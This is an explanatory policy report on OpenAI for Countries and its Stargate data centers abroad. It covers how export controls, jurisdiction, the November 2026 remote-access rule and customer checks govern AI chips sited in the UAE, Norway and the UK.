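# OpenAI for Countries and the governance of AI computing power sited abroad

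## What OpenAI is building abroad and why chips are a point of control

OpenAI for Countries is a program in which OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, offers to help foreign governments build data centers in their own countries and adapt its products to local needs. OpenAI launched it in May 2025 as an extension of Stargate, its joint venture with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank to build AI infrastructure. The program's first and largest foreign site is Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi.

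The program affects how far governments can control advanced AI. Compute governance means using control over AI chips and data centers to monitor, steer or stop what AI developers do. It is simplest when the developer, its chips and the regulator are all in one country, but a data center abroad puts the chips in another country. The home state, where the developer has its headquarters (here the United States), has authority over the company and exports of American chips. The host state, where the data center is located, controls the land, the power supply and the police.

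### What the program offers

OpenAI (2025) set out its offer on May 7, 2025, in *Introducing OpenAI for Countries*. It has five parts:

- data centers inside the partner country, which OpenAI presents as a support for the country's sovereignty over its data;
- a customized ChatGPT for citizens, in the local language, with uses in health care, education and public services;
- continued work on security and safety controls, including the physical security of data centers;
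- a national start-up fund, with capital from local investors and from OpenAI;
- investment by the partner country in the wider Stargate project.

OpenAI says the purpose of OpenAI for Countries is to spread "democratic AI", which it defines to include preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The first partner it announced was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies.

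The company aimed for ten projects in the first phase. By January 2026 eleven countries had signed up, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*, and each deal had a different structure. Estonia was putting ChatGPT Edu, the education version, into secondary schools. In South Korea OpenAI was exploring a flood and drought warning system with the government's water authority. Norway and the UAE were the only countries where RTÉ described OpenAI as working with other companies to build data centers. The number of countries signed up is therefore a poor guide to how many advanced chips are going abroad, since a school system can use ChatGPT without any chips being sent to its country.

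OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended this variety at a conference in Malaysia in May 2025 (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*, Fortune). He argued that countries that could not afford a data center on the Emirati scale could still take part. "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering," he said. Kiril Evtimov, chief technology officer of the Emirati AI company G42, was more guarded on the same panel. He thought governments would have to be inventive, for instance by using open-source models for some public services where other costs grew too high, and added that "this is probably as sovereign as it will get".

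### Three sites and their tenants

At a large data center, one company may own the building or the chips, another may run them, and a tenant uses the computing power under contract. OpenAI has mostly sought to be a tenant, which the industry calls an "offtaker". The program's three best-known sites compare as follows.

| | Stargate UAE | Stargate Norway | Stargate UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned power | 1 gigawatt (GW), within a 5 GW campus | 230 megawatts (MW), with an ambition of 290 MW more | No figure at launch; 8,000 chips, perhaps 31,000 later |
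| Owner | Consortium under G42's lead | Nscale | Nscale, under the 2025 plan |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle, under the 2025 plan | Nscale, with a venture to manage the facilities | Nscale, under the 2025 plan |
| OpenAI's role | First customer and joint operator | At first the prospective tenant; since April 2026 a customer of Microsoft, the tenant | Prospective tenant |
| Status in late 2026 | Under construction; no confirmation that the first 200 MW is running | Under construction; 100 MW due for completion in 2027 | On hold since April 2026 |

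The Abu Dhabi project dates from President Trump's visit in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) that G42 would lead a consortium with American partners to build and invest in the infrastructure. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, published a week later, names Oracle, the chip designer Nvidia, the network company Cisco and SoftBank as the other partners and pairs the Abu Dhabi cluster with Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the United States. The partners said in a joint press release that G42 would build the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

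Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls the owner, G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report of September 11. Under the 2025 plan, American companies would therefore run machines inside a project that his company leads.

OpenAI expected the first 200 MW to go live in 2026. Reuters still gave that date in September. Its sources expected work on the first phase to continue with added protection from aerial attack, though officials now leaned toward spreading the rest of the campus across the country. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* also gave 2026 as the opening date on October 26. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a company newswire item of November 17, described the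 200 MW as "supposed to be live this year". Both later items may just repeat the original target. With six weeks of the year left, there was no public confirmation that any of the capacity was running.

The Norwegian site has changed hands more than once on paper. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, from July 2025, describes a campus near Narvik, in northern Norway, with 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale, a company that builds and rents out AI data centers, would design and build the campus and own it equally with the Norwegian industrial group Aker. OpenAI would be an initial customer, taking about half of the capacity according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*.

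In March 2026 Aker and Nscale folded the joint venture into Nscale, and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder. A month later, Microsoft replaced OpenAI as the planned tenant. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Nscale held talks but never reached an agreement, while Microsoft, which already had a $6.2 billion commitment at Narvik, agreed to rent another 30,000 Nvidia chips. But an OpenAI spokesperson told the trade publication ITPro, in *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, that the company was "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" and would get computing power there through Microsoft.

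That arrangement probably explains why Norwegian coverage still differs on whose site it is. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, named OpenAI as the customer as late as September. Fenstad also reported that the builder Hent had contracts for three buildings totalling 100 MW, due for completion in 2027, so the target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026 is well out of reach unless there is capacity elsewhere on the campus. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV* describes a venture between Nscale and the regional energy group Nordkraft to manage the facilities day to day.

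OpenAI's commitment to the British project was the weakest. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), the company promised only to "explore" renting up to 8,000 chips from Nscale in early 2026. The chips would be at several sites, but the only one named was Cobalt Park in north-east England. OpenAI paused the plan on April 9, 2026. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Bloomberg reported the decision in the context of OpenAI's effort to rein in spending before a public listing.

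British observers doubted the official reasons for the pause. In Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK*, Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of IT for the British government, accepted that energy costs and uncertainty over copyright law were real concerns but thought they were unlikely to be the only reasons. He suggested that the pause might also be a way to press ministers for clearer support. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones called the appeal to regulation "laughable", given that the rest of Europe has similar rules. Cobalt Park had about 35 MW of data center capacity of all kinds at the time, and nobody had applied for planning permission to add more.

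Microsoft's tenancies have been no more stable. Seglsten (2026), in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*, reported in November that Microsoft had pulled out as main customer of Nscale's first British data center because a lack of grid power had delayed the site, and had then declined an option to more than double a contract in Texas. According to Seglsten, Narvik remained a joint project with Microsoft. Because tenants can change in this way, a government cannot tell whose models run in a data center from its ownership, which is usually a matter of public record.

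### Training or inference

How a tenant uses the chips matters as much as who the tenant is. In training, a developer runs thousands of closely connected chips, often for weeks or months, to produce the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do tasks.

Most of OpenAI's statements about its foreign sites suggest they will be used for inference. In its British announcement, the clearest of these, OpenAI said the chips would let its models run locally "for specialist use cases where jurisdiction matters", such as critical public services, finance and national security. In Abu Dhabi, OpenAI speaks of serving users within a 2,000-mile radius, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has described the finished cluster as enough to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced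 models. The Norwegian announcement is vaguer. In it, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the site would help drive "the next wave of AI breakthroughs", which could mean inference or training. None of the three launch announcements rules out training.

A state that controls a training site has some say over whether a new model gets made. Shutting down an inference site interrupts a service that the developer may be able to supply from elsewhere, since the model already exists. But even a foreign site used only for inference creates a risk of theft. To run a model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to put a copy of the weights on machines there, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model without OpenAI. The site's inference capacity also affects how much AI labor is available in the host state, since more capacity allows more copies of a model to work at once.

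A large cluster whose stated purpose is inference could later be used for training if its network and software can support it, because Nvidia's leading data center chips can do both.

### OpenAI's security commitments

OpenAI has added three updates on the rules for foreign deployments to its program page, in May 2025, September 2025 and February 2026. The May document, *Our Approach to Security*, opens with principles that put the United States first, including keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. In it, OpenAI promises layered protection for its models, covering information security, physical infrastructure, insider threats and the supply chain. The measures include hardware security features, cryptography, and "zero-trust" networks, in which every user and machine must prove its identity for each request.

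More specifically, OpenAI promises that nobody will get access to its information systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval. It also promises to evaluate each new model's risks before deployment, because some advanced models may carry risks that are "incompatible with certain deployment environments" under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe dangers from AI. OpenAI thus reserves the right to keep its most dangerous models out of some foreign data centers.

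These are OpenAI's promises about its own conduct. The document sets no threshold at which a model becomes too risky for a given country, provides for no outside inspector, and does not specify what OpenAI would do if a host government demanded access to the machines. The promise about personnel applies less well to Narvik than to a site that OpenAI helps to operate, because at Narvik OpenAI is a customer of one of the site's customers and other companies' staff look after the building.

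The September update concerns the principles that guide the program. OpenAI publishes such principles in a document on how its models should behave, and the October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has a section of "red-line principles". The February update is about localizing ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published the same day, confirmed that the red lines apply to deployments under OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI will not let its models be used to enable mass surveillance, persecution, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, to manipulate people, or to erode their part in civic life. In ChatGPT, localization may change language and tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If local law forces OpenAI to leave something out, the answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

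The red lines govern what OpenAI's models do, wherever they run, but not the other uses of a data center. If a host government or another tenant ran a different company's model on chips in the same building, any limit on that model would have to come from a contract or public law.

### Why governments can use chips as a lever

Governments can use law to regulate AI through chips because chips are physical. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and send across borders, and skilled people can move. In February 2024, more than a year before OpenAI for Countries began, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, some of them then at OpenAI, published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper argued that computing power suits regulation better than the other ingredients of AI because it is detectable, countable and excludable, and because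 very few companies make it.

The sites above illustrate each of these properties. A cluster on the scale of Stargate UAE needs so much land, electricity and cooling that it is hard to hide. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show the site, whose location was not public at the time. Two people familiar with the matter later confirmed the location to Reuters. It is near an air base that hosts American troops.

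An outsider can also roughly estimate how many chips a site would hold from the power capacity in a planning document or an electricity connection. The original Norwegian plan put 100,000 chips in 230 MW, or about 2.3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and all other uses. At that rate, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would hold about 87,000 chips and the full gigawatt about 435,000. Newer chips draw different amounts of power, so these estimates are only orders of magnitude.

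Chips are excludable, meaning a government can keep them from a particular buyer. The United States does this through export rules that determine who in the UAE may receive advanced chips. Such rules are workable because the industry is concentrated in a few companies. All three Stargate sites were to use chips from Nvidia, which relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to produce its most advanced designs. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

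Sastry and colleagues saw three uses for control over computing power. Visibility means knowing who is building what, for example by requiring developers or cloud companies to report very large training runs. Allocation means directing computing power toward some people or purposes. The Narvik plan included a small element of allocation, since Aker and Nscale were to work on priority access for Norwegian start-ups and researchers. Enforcement means withholding chips, or cutting off a user's access to them, to stop or punish a breach of the rules.

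They also warned that badly designed controls could harm privacy and concentrate power, and that controlling chips becomes less effective as better algorithms and hardware reduce the number needed for a given capability. Siting chips abroad also weakens control, because the home state's power to deny access is greatest before the chips leave the factory or the port. Once they are installed in Abu Dhabi, that power depends on American companies obeying American law there and on the host wanting the next shipment.

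## Who has legal authority over a model trained or run abroad

More than one government can claim legal authority over the same data center. Three grounds for such a claim matter at a site like Stargate UAE:

- Territory: a state may regulate what happens on its own soil, and conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. The UAE can apply its law to the building in Abu Dhabi and to everyone who works in it.
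- Nationality: a state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The United States can give orders to OpenAI and Oracle about what they do in Abu Dhabi.
- The item: American export law follows the chip. An advanced chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology stays under American rules when someone ships it to the UAE or passes it to a new user there.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that territory and nationality are recognized principles of international law. Control through the chips themselves depends on America's position in the chip industry, and the paper warns that it could weaken if other countries adopt substitute technologies. These grounds for authority are separate, so if Oracle left the Abu Dhabi project, Washington would lose its claim over the site through Oracle but keep its claim over the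 chips.

### Authority on paper and control in practice

A government with a valid legal claim may still be unable to enforce it. Richardson and colleagues note that actual control, such as the ability to obtain data or restrict the use of chips, depends on enforcement power, the cooperation of companies and agreements between states. In *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), the network engineer Sergio Cruzes similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty (the ability to see what a system is doing and act on it).

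Suppose an Emirati court ordered the operators in Abu Dhabi to hand over a copy of OpenAI's model weights, and the US government forbade them to comply. Both governments would have a recognized basis for their orders. The outcome would depend on who held the encryption keys, whose staff were in the building, whether the police were willing to enter, and what each government could do to the companies afterwards.

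Richardson and colleagues also estimated how often nationality could give Washington a claim over data centers abroad. They searched 193 countries and found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 of them. A company counted as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it. The researchers counted well-known cloud companies by default, then checked each case by hand to remove firms that had supplied only money or hardware.

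American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the shares were 27% and 56%. Operators from the host country accounted for only 11% of total value. The paper's discussion puts foreign operators at about 53% of value, but that figure appears to include Chinese companies operating inside China. Without them it is about 49%.

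These numbers are rough. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate existed. The numbers use investment value as a proxy for computing power, although construction costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts on chips. The researchers did not identify an operator for 53% of projects, which made up 36% of the total investment value. American firms held about 75% of the value of the remaining projects, so the 48% figure may be too low. The researchers' standard search included "sovereign compute projects", which probably skewed the sample toward government-backed projects.

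The paper combines the 48% with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, and concludes that Washington may have a legal claim over about 76% of the total. That figure counts a site in Abu Dhabi the same as one in Virginia, although only the Abu Dhabi site is within reach of another government's police.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

For Stargate UAE, the most detailed American law concerns the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, set the current terms in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a final rule that took effect on July 10, 2026. It moved the UAE into a more favorable group of countries for many military and industrial goods. For advanced AI chips it kept a license as the default, with an exception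 where the "ultimate consignee" and all end users are on an approved-entity list. The list has three parts:

- Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries;
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

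A single unlisted end user restores the license requirement. BIS also promised to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an Emirati technology investor. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that this promise authorizes nothing by itself, so MGX still needs a license for each transaction unless another exception applies.

The separate American restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply after approval, but approval removes an opportunity for oversight. When BIS grants a license, it can attach conditions to that shipment, for instance on security or on who may use the chips. A company on the list can receive its next shipment without applying for a license.

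A further BIS rule, effective November 19, 2026, has made the legal position less clear. In July, BIS based the UAE license requirement for the most powerful chips on a worldwide requirement that it otherwise enforced only for certain countries and companies. The November rule abolished that worldwide requirement. However, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) presents its new country restrictions as an addition to "current license requirements". This suggests that BIS meant to keep the default license requirement for the UAE, and the analysis below assumes that it did.

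### If G42's approval lapses

G42 may have to become a U.S. company to keep its approval. In its explanation of the July rule, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 would have to apply again if they failed to "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define the phrase. The phrase could refer to where the companies are incorporated, where they are headquartered or who owns them, and each meaning would leave the Emirati side with a different degree of control. The binding text provides more simply that the authorization expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice.

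The effect on Stargate UAE depends on who counts as the consignee. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the ultimate consignee as the principal party abroad that receives the goods, not a freight forwarder or other intermediary. The end user is the party abroad that receives and ultimately uses them, and may be the same company. It is unclear from the project's launch announcements who fills these roles. Under the announced plan, G42 would build the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, so the consignee is most likely G42 or a company under its control, but Oracle could also take delivery.

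Suppose Nvidia has chips ready for Abu Dhabi on April 7, 2027, and BIS has done nothing. If G42 is the consignee, the shipment needs a license, even though OpenAI and Oracle are still on the list. If Oracle is the consignee, and Oracle and OpenAI are the only end users, the chips can ship without one.

If the consignee is a separate company that the consortium set up to own the site, it may need its own approval or a license even before April. The list covers all subsidiaries of the approved American companies, but the only Emirati companies it names are G42, G42 Cloud Technology and Core42.

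G42 could ask BIS to renew its approval. The Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, would then have 30 days to decide. BIS could license individual shipments in the meantime.

A lapse would not disable chips already on site. But the rule covers transfers within the UAE as well as imports, so another company would need a license to transfer its chips to G42.

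### What chip licensing leaves out

Export licensing determines who may receive a chip, but it has had much less to do with what people then run on it. In a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The November rule narrows that position for large-scale access by companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The chip rules place no general duty on OpenAI to test a model before training or running it in Abu Dhabi.

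The United States came close to adopting a much broader system. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers do not publish the weights. The threshold was 10^26 computational operations in training, and models less capable than the best openly available one would have been exempt.

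The control also extended to models trained abroad. Under an older principle of export law, goods made in a foreign factory can fall under American rules if the factory depends on American technology. BIS applied this principle to AI by treating controlled chips as major components of a plant and model weights as the plant's product. If OpenAI or G42 had used such chips in Abu Dhabi to train a closed model above the threshold, the model would therefore have been subject to American export law from the start.

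The rule was less strict for American companies abroad than for Emirati ones. OpenAI could have kept its weights at its own facility in Abu Dhabi without a license if it met set security standards. An application to transfer those weights to an Emirati company would have faced a presumption of denial. The rule added no restrictions on using a model through an app or programming interface.

The Diffusion Rule also limited where computing power could go. An American company with a general authorization to build data centers around the world could have placed no more than 50% of its AI computing power outside the United States, no more than 25% outside a group made up of the United States and 18 close partners, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. The group included Norway and the United Kingdom but not the UAE.

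An Emirati owner would have faced a limit based on total processing performance (TPP), the American measure of a chip's computing power, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. For a company with a national authorization, the limit in any one country would have reached 5.064 billion TPP in 2027. The full gigawatt at Stargate UAE would have exceeded that limit. The previous section's estimate of 435,000 chips comes to about 6.9 billion TPP even if each chip is only as powerful as Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. The partners would have had to divide the chips among several authorized companies or get another form of approval.

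Companies never had to comply with these limits, because BIS announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the main compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the category for model weights no longer exists. BIS kept its worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The United States therefore has detailed rules on moving chips to Abu Dhabi but no longer has a specific export control on the frontier models that run on them.

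China proposed a different approach in October 2026, with draft controls on deploying restricted models overseas. Such controls could limit a Chinese developer's ability to put its model in a foreign data center, regardless of who made the chips.

### A model trained in Abu Dhabi and sold in California and the EU

Most of the remaining law applies to developers and markets. Suppose OpenAI trained a new model entirely in Abu Dhabi and offered it to customers in California, New York and the European Union.

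California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The definition does not depend on where the chips are. OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco, would have the same duties for a model trained abroad as for one trained in Texas. It would have to publish its safety framework, issue a report when it released the model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, so the law can apply before a sale. The state would find it much harder to pursue an Emirati developer with no office or customers in California.

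New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Under that wording, offering a model to New Yorkers would be enough for the act to apply. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, which focuses on the developer.

The EU AI Act is the clearest case of authority through the market. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to its recitals, the duty to have a copyright policy applies wherever the model was trained. The act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra obligations, including protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack (Ansari, *Beyond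 Training*, 2026). European regulators could therefore ask OpenAI how it secures the weights in Abu Dhabi. If the answer was unsatisfactory, they could fine the company or restrict the model in Europe, but they could not send inspectors into the building without Emirati consent.

Europe's authority is less certain before the model goes on sale. The act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Read broadly, this exemption would cover the training run in Abu Dhabi and all the tests that followed, even if something went badly wrong during them.

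Good arguments support a narrower reading. Ansari cites legal research by Matteo Pistillo, who found that the act applies to AI systems in internal use, with only narrow exceptions. The act also requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen before training ends. That duty would make little sense if the act did not apply before release.

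The dispute is partly about when internal use stops being research. It is hard to describe a model as merely a test subject when OpenAI's engineers rely on it every day to write code. But the act defines putting a system into service in terms of use in the EU, so European regulators would have a weak claim over a model that OpenAI used only in Abu Dhabi and San Francisco. Ansari adds that the practical duties for internal use are still undeveloped.

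A developer that moves its training run to Abu Dhabi is still subject to all of these laws if it keeps selling in the same places. Moving abroad affects enforcement more than legal coverage, because regulators in Sacramento or Brussels would depend largely on what OpenAI told them about the site.

### What local law can require of ChatGPT

The host state also has authority over what a model may tell people in its territory, even if the model runs on chips elsewhere, because the government can regulate or block the service. The UAE's 2021 law on rumors and cybercrime, for example, makes it an offense to spread news online that contradicts official announcements.

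In its February 2026 localization policy, OpenAI promises to flag what local law makes it leave out of ChatGPT and to identify any information it adds. An Emirati version could therefore omit a disputed fact with a notice to the user, or include an official statement with a label. The policy would not allow it to present the official account as settled fact if the evidence was against it.

These promises cover products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. If an Emirati ministry built its own chatbot on OpenAI's models, the red lines against surveillance, persecution and manipulation would still apply, but the specific promise to flag omissions would not. The policy also does not cover a law that bans both the content and the notice that it was omitted. Under such a law, OpenAI would have to break its own policy, break the law or withdraw the product.

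## Checking who uses the chips and where they are

A chip can be in the right country and still be used for a customer that the US government wants to exclude. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips on behalf of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The chips were in Johor, at a data center of the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, so a location check would have found nothing wrong. By November 24, 2026, the Malaysian government was preparing an advisory for data center operators.

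Overseeing a foreign data center involves checking three separate things: where the chips are, who is using them, and what they are computing. Most proposals cover only one of these.

| Measure | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-delay check | Roughly where a chip is | Users and workloads |
| Secure chip identity | Which chip is replying | Location, unless combined with a delay check |
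| Physical inspection | Which chips are in the building that day | Remote users, and changes after the visit |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | Whether large customers are from China or another arms-embargoed country | Other customers, and most uses |
| Know-your-customer check (KYC) | Who a customer is and who owns it | What the customer computes |
| Provider records and power data | How much computing a customer does | Its purpose |
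| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has performed | Whether the resulting model is dangerous |

### The remote-access rule, step by step

The most important new check on users is the interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. Its purpose is to stop companies from avoiding limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries. It works as follows:

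1. **The end use triggers the license requirement.** An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center, wherever it is, if the exporter knows that the site will provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. In export law "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot protect itself by avoiding questions.
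2. **The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP.** It applies to a single data center or to linked ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
3. **Later changes count.** A data center may start serving such a customer after its chips arrive. The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer then needs a license, even if it had no part in the original sale.
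4. **Companies must check ownership.** Data centers and chip exporters have to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the restricted countries.
5. **Existing services have 90 days.** A data center that already served such customers above the threshold must get a license by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
6. **Commercial recommender systems are exempt.** These are the systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

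The Bureau of Industry and Security will review license applications case by case. The penalty for missing the deadline will matter most to operators that want to buy more American chips.

The recommender exemption is hard to police because it depends on the workload as well as the customer. The same Nvidia chips can rank videos one day and train a language model the next, so an operator that relies on the exemption needs some evidence of what its customer is running.

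### How much computing the threshold allows

Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s. A server with eight of these chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 760 chips need roughly one megawatt.

The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the threshold. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 Blackwell chips fill a 100 MW data center, or about 2.9 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 334 chips also need about one megawatt. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold about 70,000 B200s, somewhat fewer than the Norwegian plan's ratio implied. With either chip, the threshold is about half a percent of the first phase's capacity.

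This is a strict limit on training. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations, the point at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. A customer just under the limit at one site could not train a frontier model there in a useful amount of time, but it could still adapt an existing model or run one for many users.

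Whether a data center needs a license also depends on how BIS counts its customers' computing power. The rule's preamble refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the threshold in terms of "companies". A data center serving ten Chinese firms with 700 H100s each would need no license if BIS counted each customer separately, but would be at more than nine times the limit if BIS added them together. A single customer might also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers, which the provision on linked sites would not obviously cover.

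### Licenses for five more countries

The November rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system.

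An exception covers recipients with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the exception depends on monthly reports to the government. Morrison Foerster specifies that the party sending or transferring the chips must file them.

The exception clearly covers a data center in Johor that Microsoft owns and uses itself. A site on the Abu Dhabi model, where a local company owns the cluster and OpenAI rents it, is harder to classify. Morrison Foerster describes the exception as available to an American "ultimate consignee" or "end user". On that reading, being the end user might be enough for OpenAI, even if a Malaysian partner took delivery. The preamble refers more narrowly to chips "destined to" American companies, which could exclude a local owner. If the local partner also used some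 of the chips or rented them to local customers, it would probably need a license for those.

A developer that wants to avoid this uncertainty has a reason to own the chips itself or rent them from an American company. Either choice would give the host country less control over the site. It would also make the project more sensitive to a change of tenant, since a cluster might qualify for the exception with OpenAI as its user and lose it if a local company took over the contract.

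*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says the rule has already affected business in Southeast Asia. It cites a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put related loans on hold.

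### Chinese customers at Emirati data centers

Critics of the July 2026 rule for the UAE argued that it would make Chinese remote access easier. Just Security reasoned that Washington had limited such access through export licenses, so the limits would disappear once approved companies no longer needed licenses. Commerce had attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the Blackwell chips it approved for G42 in November 2025.

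This criticism was largely right when it appeared. Under BIS's long-standing position on cloud services, G42 could have rented computing power in an approved cluster to a Chinese company, unless the work fell under a separate ban, such as the one on helping to develop weapons of mass destruction.

The November rule has closed much of the gap because end-use controls still apply to approved companies. If G42 let Alibaba use 1,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi, the change of use would require a license. A supplier that knew of the arrangement would also need a license for new shipments.

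However, the new rule does not restore the review that licensing required before chips were shipped. BIS now depends on G42, Oracle and their suppliers to recognize a restricted customer and apply for a license.

The remote-access rule also does not cover several kinds of customer and use. A Saudi or Indian company can rent any amount of computing power without triggering it. So can a start-up that Chinese founders have moved to Singapore, if its headquarters are really there and it has no Chinese parent. The rule would not apply if a permitted customer used the chips to develop a dangerous model, although another end-use control might if the purpose was a weapons program.

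Chips inside the United States are a further exception. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The November rule does not change this, because it regulates exports and transfers of chips in foreign countries.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department authority over remote access to chips, so its control would no longer depend on a chip being moved. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li (2026) in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. On December 4, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending legislation.

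### Know-your-customer checks

Banks must verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious payments. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed a similar role for companies that rent out computing power. These providers would secure the systems they host, keep records for the authorities, verify what customers report and help enforce the rules by cutting off violators.

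Providers already collect much of the necessary information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists chip types, chip-hours, network layout, bandwidth and power use, which providers record for billing and fraud detection. Heim and colleagues rated the use of such data "highly feasible". Ansari also describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a legal threshold. Providers would not need to read customers' code or data to do this.

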